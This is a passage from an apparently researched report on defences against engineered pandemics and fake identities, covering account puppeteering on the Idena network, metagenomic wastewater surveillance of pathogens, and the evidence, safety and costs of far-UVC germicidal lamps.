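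These protections stopped bots from passing the puzzles throughout the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, and kept account sales from becoming a serious problem. But groups of accounts began to send their earnings to a single address at the same time, which suggested that one operator held the secret keys to all of them. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to paying more than 500 people to take the tests or find others who would. Some participants used altered software that hid their own keys from them.

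Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators "puppeteers". An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per test, for up to half an hour of work. Puppeteers worked in places such as Indonesia and Russia, where median wages were about 72 cents and $2.18 an hour, so they could pay the going rate and keep most of the money. An Egyptian operator sent a video of children taking part.

Idena first tried adding warnings to the puzzles, but few participants reacted. In March 2021 it allowed people to delegate their accounts openly to a pool. This made the pools visible and gave each pool only one vote, but it also made them cheaper to run. Suppose that a pool has a accounts, that each earns c from tests and m from helping to run the blockchain, and that t is the cost of a participant's time and n the cost of keeping a computer online. The pool's profit changed as follows:

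before: a(c + m − t − n)

after: a(c + m − t) − n

A pool of 100 accounts now needed one computer instead of 100. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 percent of the network, while the share of independent accounts fell from 62 to 27 percent.

Idena reached a crisis in May 2022, shortly after peaking at 15,778 accounts. By then 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts and about 48 percent of the rewards. They sold their earnings immediately, which pushed down the coin's price, and so few independent computers remained that members feared a takeover. The network survived because each pool had only one vote. Independent accounts still had about 89 percent of the votes, and they replaced equal rewards with a system based partly on how much money each account had locked up.

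The 40 percent figure is an inference, because private agreements leave no trace on a blockchain and some participants may have handed over their keys knowingly. But operators who controlled about 14 percent of all accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues also left out 84 medium-sized pools, many of which probably worked the same way.

Idena's puzzles showed that a human was present during the test, but not who controlled the account for the rest of the month. Passports, wallets and iris scans also don't show who controls an account after the check. Puppeteering spread on Idena after the network made accounts hard to sell, so World's measures against selling may also push buyers towards renting. Idena worsened the problem by paying everyone who passed. The EU wallet will not do this, but operators have a similar reason to recruit people for any website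 where an extra account is worth money.

Idena's success against bots may not last. Idena added visual noise to its puzzle images in August 2022 to confuse AI, but models from late 2026 could probably solve the puzzles anyway.

### Which route reaches the most people

Of these routes, passport and identity-card apps have the widest coverage in late 2026, though the evidence is poor. Self claims more than 15 million users in its App Store listing but doesn't state how many have registered a document. The gap between the two numbers could be large, as it is for World's app. The clearest figure for ZKPassport is 17,000 identity checks in a single token sale, reported in CryptoDiffer's *Aztec Labs Acquires ZKPassport Developer Obsidion* (2026).

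Even if all of Self's users had registered, they would make up about 0.2 percent of the world's population, slightly fewer people than World has verified. Human Passport combines many weaker signs of personhood, such as receipts from Uber and Amazon. The Holonym Foundation, which runs it, says it had over 2 million accounts at the end of 2025. Only about 436,000 of them had been recorded on a blockchain.

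The EU wallet could overtake all of these soon after it launches. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and the law will require some services to accept the wallet, an advantage no private scheme has. Those services, such as banks, mostly need to know who their customers are already. The wallet would help much less on an anonymous forum trying to stop one person from posing as many, unless it gains a marker that limits each person to one account.

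## Metagenomic early warning of new pathogens

Outbreaks are usually discovered when patients arrive with symptoms that doctors cannot explain. A virus that spreads for weeks before making anyone seriously ill could be in dozens of countries by then, and an attacker might design one to do that. Metagenomic sequencing could detect such a virus earlier, because it reads the genetic material in a sample without anyone having to choose a pathogen to test for.

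The method has detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people. But the main US network using it covers about 4 percent of the population, and no such monitoring system is known to have given the first warning of a new pathogen.

### From sample to warning

People shed viruses into toilets and sinks, so a day's inflow at a sewage treatment plant can contain traces from more than a million people. Aircraft waste provides the same kind of sample from travellers. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, also collects nasal swabs in Boston and sequences them in batches. Air samplers can monitor single buildings and places without sewers. Lungfish, an American university project, used them at a hospital in southern Zambia and found COVID-19 circulating, which surprised the staff.

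A laboratory concentrates the viruses in the sample, extracts the genetic material and sequences it as a huge number of short fragments, called reads. Very few of these reads are useful. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) puts the share from human viruses in American city sewage at about one in 10,000. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers.

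Software then compares the reads with the genomes of known pathogens. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a second check, for engineered viruses, which looks for reads that seem to join pieces of different genomes. This check once found an engineered version of cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, which came from harmless vaccine research. Experts used to review every flagged read, but as the volume grew, they might soon have had more than they could handle. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the experts' load by about 80 percent, according to SecureBio. Finally, someone confirms the result and tells the health department.

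Both checks depend on recognising something familiar, so a laboratory could sequence a natural virus unlike any known pathogen without setting off an alarm. Software cannot simply flag everything unfamiliar, because sewage is full of unknown viruses. Lungfish and its partners reconstructed more than 20,000 viral genomes from 321 samples. Most were previously uncatalogued, and only a small fraction looked capable of infecting humans. Software could instead look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common, as an epidemic virus would, but with weekly sampling the trend would take several weeks to detect.

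### PCR, capture panels and untargeted sequencing

PCR is still the cheapest way to monitor a known virus, but it can fail if a mutation removes the stretch of genome it copies.

SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, written by a scientist who has designed dozens of PCR tests for sewage, uses mpox to show how a PCR test can miss a new strain. Laboratories had a test for clade I, the deadlier of the two main types, but the new strain lacked the segment that the test looked for. An outbreak of this strain began in September 2023, scientists identified it in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August. Metagenomic sequencing could have avoided much of this delay, but only if someone had been sequencing samples in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the outbreak began.

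A capture panel is a compromise between PCR and sequencing everything in a sample. It uses probes, short pieces of genetic material that stick to matching sequences, to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. A large panel can cover thousands of viruses, including many that nobody suspected were present. But it can miss a virus that differs too much from all its probes, and an attacker, perhaps with AI's help, could redesign a virus to evade them.

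Untargeted sequencing can also read the genetic material of unknown pathogens, but it is expensive because the laboratory must pay to sequence all the bacteria in the sample as well.

### How many people must be infected first

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, made the first quantitative estimate of how well this works. Their study, published in *The Lancet Microbe*, combined sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. From these they calculated the share of reads that would come from a virus if 1 percent of the population caught it in a week. If r is this share, c is the percentage of people infected so far, and detection takes k reads of the virus in total, the number of reads to sequence each week is:

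n = k / (r × c)

In one Californian study, r for SARS-CoV-2 was about 2.4 in ten million. A laboratory would therefore have to sequence about 420 million reads a week to collect 100 reads of the virus by the time 1 percent of people had been infected, and a hundred times as many to do so by the time 0.01 percent had been infected.

In an Ohio study, r for the same virus was about 600 times lower. Grimm and colleagues suggest that stormwater, the time waste spends in the pipes, temperature and laboratory methods contribute to such differences. The sensitivity of one site is therefore a poor guide to that of another. Sensitivity also depends on the type of virus. Norovirus infects the gut and is abundant in sewage, so in one study 870,000 reads a week would have been enough to detect it at 1 percent. None of the four studies found influenza A in untargeted samples.

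The table gives their estimates of the yearly cost of monitoring one site, with detection at 100 reads. Each range runs from the most to the least favourable study.

| Virus and method | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
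| SARS-CoV-2, capture panel | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The panel made early detection of SARS-CoV-2 far cheaper because it included that virus. For norovirus, which it did not include, using the panel cut the virus's share of the reads fivefold in one study but raised it 25-fold in another. Such a panel therefore could not reliably detect a new virus.

Untargeted sequencing has probably become cheaper than these figures suggest, since the American samples date from 2020 to 2022. McLaren estimates that about $1,000 of sequencing per city sample would now detect SARS-CoV-2 once one person in 1,000 is infected. That figure leaves out staff and other laboratory costs.

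These numbers show roughly how early a warning could come. Suppose a new virus is as abundant in sewage as SARS-CoV-2 was in the Californian study. It starts with one person in a city of a million, and total infections double every three days. A laboratory sequencing a billion reads a week would collect 100 reads of the virus by day 36, after about 4,200 infections. If ten reads were enough for a warning, it would have them by day 26, after about 420 infections. Buterin's one-month deadline covered both the alarm and a preventive drug.

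### CASPER

The main American network for untargeted sequencing is CASPER, a coalition of SecureBio, several university laboratories and a national laboratory. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. Sewers at these sites serve 13 million people. The samples produced 1.2 trillion read pairs, each pair being one fragment read from both ends. SecureBio puts the public total at 1.3 trillion reads.

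CASPER's measurements of COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) followed the trends in PCR tests and clinical data, which is good evidence that the network can track common viruses. But sites averaged only 45 samples each over two years, less than one a fortnight, probably because many joined late. A gap of several weeks between samples would seriously delay detection of a new epidemic, though it would matter little for tracking seasonal influenza.

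The network's best results concern measles. It first detected the wild virus from a single case among more than a million people whose sewage drains to one sampling point. By spring 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. These detections are consistent with Grimm and colleagues' estimates, because a few reads can be enough to recognise a virus as well known as measles, and one person's waste can by chance be well represented in a sample.

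SecureBio acknowledges that the 21 detections do not show how sensitive the network is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) provides a small comparison from Wisconsin, where wastewater surveillance identified one of two unrelated measles cases in February 2026.

The network's fastest warning took seven days, and most still take longer. It found measles in a sample it collected on 9 March 2026, and a local health agency learned of the result on 16 March. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(7/3), or about five, in that time. With weekly sampling, an average of three and a half days also pass between an infection and the next sample, which brings the growth to about elevenfold. SecureBio sees a way to cut the seven days to five and eventually, with heavy investment,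 to three. Between sample and notice, cases would then roughly triple in five days or double in three.

### Airports

Travellers carry a new virus between continents within days, so airports are an obvious place to look for one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme monitors international arrivals by testing nasal swabs from passengers and waste from aircraft.

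McLaren and colleagues used samples from this programme to compare aircraft waste at Boston's Logan airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. The share of reads from human viruses was typically 13 times higher in the aircraft waste. This waste does not pass through miles of sewer pipe full of bacteria, and the cold tanks and disinfectant on board may keep microbes from growing. At one infection per 1,000 people, sequencing enough to detect SARS-CoV-2 would cost about $1,000 with sewage and $75 with aircraft waste.

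The comparison is based on four days of samples from one airport and one treatment plant. Aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people than a city's sewage, so it is more likely to contain nothing from the first few people infected. Testing it cannot detect an infected passenger who does not use the toilet on board.

The CDC has also tried sampling the air, in a project at four US airports from October 2023 to August 2024. O'Connor and colleagues (2026) found SARS-CoV-2 in 98.3 percent of the samples and influenza A in 17.2 percent. The influenza results rose and fell with national cases, but the SARS-CoV-2 results did not correlate significantly with the other measurements. A test that is almost always positive does little to show when a virus becomes more common. The project used PCR and targeted sequencing, so it did not test whether air samples could reveal an unknown virus.

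### The 2026 World Cup

In the largest recent trial of a capture panel, the wastewater analysis company Biobot worked with Baylor College of Medicine during the 2026 football World Cup. They looked for more than 3,000 viruses at 14 sites serving about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that they identified 983 viral species, 133 of them relevant to human health. The programme found measles in places with and without reported cases, and no Ebola or similarly dangerous viruses.

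Matus and Harrison, who work for Biobot, report sequencing 579 samples, but the weekly sampling they describe at 14 sites over ten weeks would produce only 140. The reported total is about four samples per site per week. Each site may have supplied several samples at a time, or the total may include repeat tests or other locations. The explanation matters for judging the programme because taking four samples a week gives a better chance of detecting a rare virus than taking one, but costs more.

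Wastewater from a single site contained rubella. Its level stayed flat from week to week, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. A search found a nearby facility that made rubella antibodies and viral antigens. Matus and Harrison concluded that the facility was the most likely source, but they couldn't confirm this because there was no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

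The rubella and SecureBio's engineered cytomegalovirus both show that sewage monitoring can pick up a virus from a laboratory. This is encouraging for defence against a deliberate release, but these were relatively easy cases. Both viruses were already known, and a steady discharge from a building gives investigators weeks to work out what it is, whereas an attacker's virus might be present in only a few people at first.

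Most monitoring during the World Cup was more limited. Scientific American's *The World Cup could be a petri dish for disease* reports that many sites relied on PCR and host-city dashboards tracked five common viruses.

### Britain and continental Europe

Britain has put more effort into sequencing samples from patients. A programme that began at St Thomas' Hospital in London uses metagenomics to diagnose severe respiratory infections within hours, and in December 2024 the government announced plans to extend it to as many as 30 hospital sites. The programme helps doctors diagnose patients even when there is no new virus, which gives hospitals a reason to keep paying for it. But it can detect a new virus only after someone is ill enough to need hospital care.

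Most European Union countries monitor sewage for known diseases, mainly by PCR. A 2024 EU directive requires health and wastewater authorities to cooperate on what to track but does not require untargeted sequencing. Switzerland, outside the EU, also tests sewage for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. According to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026), Swiss scientists now want to use the same samples to find unknown threats. This was still a plan as of late November 2026.

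### The record in real outbreaks

The worst outbreak of 2026 was a form of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 6 October. Scientists had known about the virus for nearly twenty years and had tests for it. Nuzzo argues in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026) that weaknesses in how countries supply and use such tests delayed recognition of the outbreak.

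This suggests that recognition depended on testing patients, as it usually does with Ebola. A case imported into Kenya was also discovered through a hospital patient, who died on 5 October. American sewage monitoring networks could not have detected the outbreak at its source, and many communities in the affected region have no sewers to sample. Nuzzo recommends regional sequencing laboratories and tests that cover whole families of viruses. She argues that if the world struggles to deploy a test for a known virus, it is unlikely to respond well to a new one.

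The 2026 outbreak of Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, was much smaller. On 8 May the CDC alerted American doctors to eight cases among passengers and crew of a cruise ship in the South Atlantic. Three of the patients had already died. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) summarises the alert and mentions no detection in sewage or air.

H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cattle was a fairer test, because CASPER's partners were already sequencing sewage in the country where it emerged. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus entered cattle around the end of 2023, roughly three months before officials announced the outbreak on 25 March 2024. Researchers in Missouri were sequencing sewage weekly during that time. According to a review on PREreview, they detected the cattle strain between March and May 2024, so the detections began at about the time of the official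 announcement.

This may be because the Missouri samples came from one city, while most of the early spread was in other states. The infections were also mainly in cows, so the virus would reach city sewers only through animal waste, milk or a small number of infected people. The result is therefore weak evidence against sequencing in general, but it shows that untargeted methods do not help much if the samples come from the wrong place.

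Metagenomic sequencing has sometimes detected a known disease before doctors did. Lungfish reported that in 2025 it found measles in sewage in two states before anyone had reported a case there, which gave officials time to encourage vaccination. Nobody has measured whether this prevented infections. The first warning of a pathogen new to science has still come from sick people or animals. In late 2019, Chinese laboratories used metagenomic sequencing to identify SARS-CoV-2 in fluid from patients' lungs, but they were investigating because doctors had already noticed an unusual pneumonia.

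GAO reports that CDC officials, outside experts and public health associations still consider "astute clinicians" essential to finding new diseases. This reliance on clinicians is a serious weakness against a virus designed to spread silently, because they would notice nothing unusual until late. It matters less for a virus that quickly makes people very ill.

### What officials can do with a signal

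A detection is useful only if someone acts on it. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes how its author told health officials about measles in sewage when the available PCR test could not distinguish the wild virus from the vaccine. They replied that the result was "not actionable", and he thought they were right. A false alarm could reduce the public trust that officials would need in a real outbreak.

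Sequencing removes some of this uncertainty. CASPER compared measles reads from sewage with the vaccine strain and with viruses from recent patients, and found that they matched the patients' viruses. In another case, it detected mumps downstream of an international airport and traced the sequence to a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. Without the sequence, officials might have searched for an outbreak that did not exist.

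Health departments can still have doubts about a detection when the sequence is clear. Biobot reported worrying detections to its partners in less than 12 hours on average, though this figure seems to leave out collection and sequencing. The health departments then asked how confident they should be in a weak signal, what a positive result meant, and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison say they underestimated this part of the work most.

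An unknown virus would be harder still, because officials would not know how ill it made people. They also might not know whether it came from humans, since sewage contains viruses from farms and slaughterhouses too. Their most useful first step would probably be to have a PCR test made from the new sequence and use it on hospital patients and at many more sewage sites. SecureBio is discussing how to do this faster. Vaccine developers could also begin work from the sequence before anyone had isolated the virus.

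GAO reported in July 2026 that the CDC receives data from about 1,500 wastewater sites each week, which means much of the sampling equipment is already in place. But the 18 experts GAO consulted said that local authorities lacked a strategy or guidance for using it, including help with interpreting results, and that some sampling sites were poorly chosen. The CDC replied that it guides state and local work in several ways. The experts met in spring 2025, and GAO passed on their suggestions without endorsing them as its own recommendations.

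### Who pays for it

Private donors pay for much of the American work. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for SecureBio's part of CASPER, and Inkfish supports two of CASPER's university laboratories. SecureBio was still raising money in spring 2026 for the faster system it wants. Even the centre that monitored public health during the World Cup depended on a patchwork of research funds, foundation grants and donated data, according to CIDRAP's *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, ‘scrappy’ funding to monitor public health*.

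Sequencing one sample a week from all 1,500 CDC sites would cost about $78 million a year at McLaren's estimate of $1,000 per sample. That is a small sum for a national defence programme, though staff, transport and laboratory work would add to it. The network would not need every site, since many serve small towns, and some of the money could go to airports. But it would have to keep running even if it found nothing new for ten years, and philanthropic grants rarely last that long.

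Federal support for surveillance, by contrast, declined sharply in 2025, according to Lungfish. HealthDay's *Breakdown In Federal Health Tracking Leaves U.S. Vulnerable To Outbreaks, Pandemics* (2026) describes a study that found the CDC had stopped or delayed updates to nearly half of its routinely updated health databases in 2025. Most of the affected databases covered vaccinations or vaccine-preventable diseases. Axios' *Infectious disease threats test public health* (June 2026) reported experts' warnings that existing and proposed cuts could weaken surveillance further.

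Such cuts could hurt metagenomics even where private donors pay for the sequencing. Researchers need records of ordinary cases to estimate how many infections a given number of sequencing reads represents, and an unusual sequence is easier to interpret when hospitals are also reporting unusual illness. Donors can fund more sequencing fairly quickly, but governments usually employ the local health workers who would respond to a report of an unfamiliar virus.

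## Far-UVC germicidal light

Far-UVC lamps, which shine 222-nanometre light into occupied rooms, can work against a new virus before laboratories have sequenced it or officials have decided how to respond. There is strong laboratory evidence that they make airborne microbes non-infectious, but no randomised trial has yet shown that people under the lamps catch fewer infections. Few building owners have installed them.

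### Why the wavelength matters

Older germicidal lamps contain mercury vapour and emit mostly at 254 nanometres. DNA and RNA absorb this wavelength strongly, and the damage stops microbes from copying themselves. But the light also reaches living cells in the skin and eyes and can cause burns and painful inflammation. People therefore use these lamps in empty rooms, inside air ducts, or high on a wall, where they disinfect air that drifts up towards the ceiling. Columbia University, where David Brenner's team has done much of the research on far-UVC, points out that a room disinfected in the morning is soon contaminated again because the people in it keep shedding viruses.

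DNA and RNA still absorb light at 222 nanometres, and proteins absorb it far more strongly than at 254 nanometres. A coronavirus is only about a tenth of a micrometre across and a bacterium about one micrometre, so the light gets all the way through them. The skin's outer layer of dead, protein-rich cells is typically 10 to 20 micrometres thick and absorbs nearly all of it. The eye's tear film and the outermost cells of the cornea, which the body constantly replaces, likewise absorb nearly all of the light.

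Most far-UVC lamps use a mixture of krypton and chlorine. They also produce a little light at longer wavelengths, which penetrates further, so they need a filter to block it. Every virus contains protein and either DNA or RNA, so an attacker would probably struggle to design one that far-UVC could not damage. However, some microbes take a larger dose to inactivate.

### The dose calculation

The share of microbes that survive depends on the dose D, which is the light's intensity multiplied by the time:

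surviving fraction = exp(−kD)

Here k is the microbe's susceptibility. If a certain dose leaves half the microbes infectious, twice that dose leaves a quarter.

A widely used safety limit allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) over eight hours, or 0.048 a minute. A registry entry for a Canadian trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, cites early data that light within the permitted level inactivates 90 percent of human coronaviruses in eight minutes. If the light was at this limit, the dose in that time was 0.38 mJ/cm², so:

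0.10 = exp(−k × 0.38), which gives k ≈ 6 cm²/mJ

With the same k, less than 0.1 percent of the virus would survive 25 minutes of light, which fits the entry's figure of almost complete inactivation by then.

Ventilation removes germs according to a similar curve. If the air mixes well, n air changes per hour leave exp(−nt) of the original germs after t hours. The lamp's equivalent air changes per hour are therefore k multiplied by the hourly dose:

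6 × 2.9 ≈ 17

For comparison, the CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour in workplaces, and American operating rooms need 20, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025).

The lamps give much less protection to people talking face to face. If someone breathes in virus ten seconds after another person breathes it out, the light will have inactivated only about 5 percent of it. Far-UVC mainly reduces the virus that builds up in shared air, so how useful it is against a disease depends on how much the disease spreads through that air.

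### From laboratory chambers to occupied rooms

In 2020, Columbia researchers exposed airborne droplets containing two common-cold coronaviruses to far-UVC light in a small chamber. Doses of 1.2 to 1.7 mJ/cm² inactivated 99.9 percent of the viruses. A lamp running steadily at the safety limit of 23 mJ/cm² per eight hours would deliver those doses in well under an hour.

Eadie and colleagues tested a full-sized room in 2022. They continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into a chamber with five filtered lamps and three ordinary air changes an hour. The lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. With e equivalent air changes from the lamps, the share left in the air is:

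3/(3 + e) = 0.016, so e ≈ 184

Adding more equivalent air changes brings less benefit when the number is already high. The 17 in the worked example would remove 85 percent of the germs in the same room. Follow-up work for NHS Scotland found that the chamber result held with different ventilation patterns and sampling positions. Results varied less when the light was spread evenly across the room than when it came from one place.

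The best result also needed fairly bright light. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports average intensities in the chamber of 0.1 to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²), corresponding to about 35 to 184 equivalent air changes. Eight hours at the highest intensity would deliver 78 mJ/cm², more than three times the limit used above.

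Columbia researchers then tested the lamps in an occupied room where staff clean mouse cages. The amount of infectious mouse norovirus in the air, which does not infect people, fell by 99.8 percent. Kristensen and colleagues cite this result as equivalent to 1,480 air changes per hour, at an intensity of only 0.82 µW/cm². When reductions are this large, converting them to air changes magnifies small errors. In a room with three ordinary air changes per hour, a 99 percent reduction is equivalent to 297 additional air changes per hour, while a 99.8 percent reduction is equivalent to 1,497.

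These experiments imply that k is about 6 for the coronaviruses, 19 for the chamber bacteria under the brightest light, and 500 for the mouse norovirus. Differences between microbes may explain some of the variation, but *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes airborne coronaviruses as more susceptible than the chamber bacteria, the reverse of what these figures suggest. Humidity, the fluid around the microbe, and the way researchers average the light across a room can all change the estimate of k. A designer who relies on one experiment could install far too few lamps or far too many.

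Most experiments also use droplets from a machine instead of a person's breath. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, is giving two teams about $1 million in total to study far-UVC's effect on droplets that people breathe out, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). One of the teams, at the University of Nebraska, will test both influenza and SARS-CoV-2.

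### Trials that count infections

The Canadian trial is the most direct test so far. It involved three care homes in Nova Scotia with 550 residents, who live in "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 people. Researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to 222-nanometre lamps or identical-looking lamps without far-UVC. They installed the lamps in dining rooms, corridors and other shared areas, where residents spend about three to four hours a day. AI Analytics' *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, another copy of the registry entry, gives a completion date of May 2025. The results do not appear to be public yet.

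*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an Australian trial that did not test far-UVC. The trial used commercial devices that Kristensen and colleagues describe as conventional ultraviolet. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) describes lights that shone towards the ceiling, and the trial also used fan-driven air purifiers.

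The researchers divided each of four homes into two zones. They ran the devices in one zone for six weeks, switched them all off for two weeks, and then swapped the zones. Over 110 weeks they counted 227 infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the devices on, but the plausible range ran from 23 percent lower to 9 percent higher, so the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

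A later analysis of the running totals found significantly fewer infections per week, by 12.2 percent. The team chose that method after the trial had run much longer than planned, so it is weaker evidence than the main analysis. Facilities Dive quotes Harvard researcher Michael Klompas as saying that air-cleaning technologies have so far shown a limited impact on infections.

The trial could easily have missed a benefit. The devices covered only shared areas, and residents and staff could carry infections between zones. There were also far fewer infections than expected. The trial's protocol, *Prevention of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) transmission in residential aged care* (Brass, Shoubridge and colleagues, 2021), assumed ten infections per 100 person-days without the devices, but the actual rate was about 0.24.

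Kristensen and colleagues tested far-UVC in Danish care homes. They compared ten homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. From November 2024 to April 2025, hospitals treated 86.2 infections per 10,000 resident-days among residents of the homes without lamps, compared with 10.4 in the home with lamps only in common rooms and 59.1 in the home with lamps in both. After adjustment for age, the rates in the two homes with lamps were 88 percent and 31 percent lower, respectively, than in the homes without them.

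The lamps probably did not cause most of the 88 percent difference. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and with one home in each lamp group, anything unusual about that home would look like an effect of the lamps. The home with the lowest rate cleaned its common rooms every day, while the other lamp home cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. The home with lamps in bedrooms did worse than the other lamp home, although more lamps should have given more protection, and its result was compatible with no benefit. One of the team's affiliations is UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and ask for a randomised trial.

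A convincing trial would have to be large. If r is the infection rate with lamps divided by the rate without them, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many infections for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

infections needed ≈ 31/(ln r)²

A trial would need about 65 infections to detect a halving of infections, about 630 to detect a 20 percent reduction, and about 3,500 to detect the 9 percent difference in the Australian trial. The true numbers are higher because the formula treats infections as independent, while residents of the same home infect one another. Researchers would therefore need many homes, preferably with dummy lamps in half of them, and swabs to identify the viruses. They should also put lamps in the rooms where most transmission happens. Even a large trial may find no benefit, as a British trial of air filters in 95 care homes did, according to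 CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*

Two other trials will leave part of the question open. A trial in two Bolivian hospitals will randomly assign sinks to real or dummy far-UVC lamps, but it will measure contamination on surfaces and in the air instead of infections (PreMiEr, 2026). *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to count respiratory infections in French nursing homes, each of which will spend time with and without ultraviolet devices.

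### Skin, eyes and exposure limits

The limit of 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours, for both skin and eyes, comes from the 2004 guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), when there was little research on wavelengths near 222 nanometres. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) raised its limits in 2022, after newer studies had shown how little of this light reaches living cells, and set separate values of about 161 mJ/cm² for the eyes and 479 mJ/cm² for the skin.

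The choice of exposure limit strongly affects how much air a lamp can disinfect. With a k of 6, light at ICNIRP's limit provides about 17 equivalent air changes an hour, while light at ACGIH's eye limit provides about 120.

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (2025), a review of ways to clean indoor air, cites several studies that found no acute harm to skin or eyes from far-UVC. In one, Fukui and colleagues exposed the backs of 20 volunteers to as much as 500 mJ/cm² and saw no reddening. In another, Sugihara and colleagues followed a small group of people who worked under far-UVC lamps for a year and found no eye damage. Columbia researchers also exposed hairless mice, which easily develop skin cancer from ultraviolet light, to far-UVC for 66 weeks and found no tumours caused by the lamps.

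An earlier experiment did cause reddening at low doses, probably because longer wavelengths got past the lamp's filter. A cheap lamp with a bad filter could therefore be unsafe even if far-UVC itself is safe. The human studies are too small and short to rule out rare harms from decades of exposure, especially in children or people with eye disease. The Danish trial collected questionnaires about harm, but the team discarded them because the answers were poor quality. The lamps also give off a purple glow that might disturb sleep, so the team planned from the start to keep them off in bedrooms at night.

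### Ozone and particles

Light at 222 nanometres splits some of the oxygen molecules in air, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. In 2023, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran one lamp in a sealed steel chamber of 31.5 cubic metres. The lamp produced about 19 parts per billion of ozone an hour at an estimated average intensity of 2.2 to 3.2 µW/cm².

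Ozone production rises in proportion to intensity. At ICNIRP's limit, which averages 0.8 µW/cm², a similar room would gain at most about 7 ppb an hour. The level stops rising when removal matches production:

added ozone = production per hour / air changes per hour

The lamp would add about 2 ppb of ozone to a room with three air changes an hour. With half an air change an hour, it could add 14 ppb, although walls and furniture would absorb some of that. At ACGIH's exposure limit for eyes, the increases would be about 16 and 100 ppb. The US limit for outdoor air is 70 ppb over eight hours, so in a poorly ventilated room ozone could restrict the lamps more than the risk to skin or eyes does.

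This supports the usual reply that ventilation keeps the ozone low. But ventilation also brings in ozone from outdoors, sometimes more than a lamp would produce. Ozone reacts with fragrances and cleaning products, such as those containing lemon or pine oils, to form fine particles and other pollutants. A low ozone reading doesn't rule out these pollutants, because the reactions use up the ozone.

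Few measurements come from ordinary buildings. Kristensen and colleagues found ozone levels below their instrument's detection limit in preliminary tests, but they note that most existing evidence comes from small, unoccupied spaces. They have made more thorough measurements in the Danish homes and plan to publish them separately. The amount of particles probably depends heavily on what people use to clean the room, so a single figure would not describe all buildings well.

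### Prices, rules and the number of lamps

There is no public count of far-UVC lamps in use, so exact coverage is unknown, but it is certainly small. Blueprint wrote in a March 2025 essay in *Works in Progress* that most people had never heard of the technology.

Far-UVC lamps have become easier to buy. Customers previously had to call a manufacturer, arrange a consultation and often wait for an installer. By 2026 the company Aerolamp was shipping a lamp for $500. The lamp is not certified to UL 8802, an American safety standard for germicidal ultraviolet equipment. Jeff Kaufman, who researches pathogen detection and helps run a dance that uses four of these lamps, acknowledges that the lack of certification has been a problem in conversations with possible buyers. Aerolamp is working on a version that should be certified and cheaper.

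One of Aerolamp's founders estimates that in a 250-square-foot room, the lamp clears influenza or coronavirus from about 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute. With an eight-foot ceiling, that is 30 equivalent air changes an hour. The founder advises people to buy an air filter first, partly because the estimates for far-UVC are less certain.

Equipping a large building is still expensive. The Danish home with lamps in its bedrooms needed 96 of them for 89 residents. Even at Aerolamp's price, those lamps would cost $48,000 before installation.

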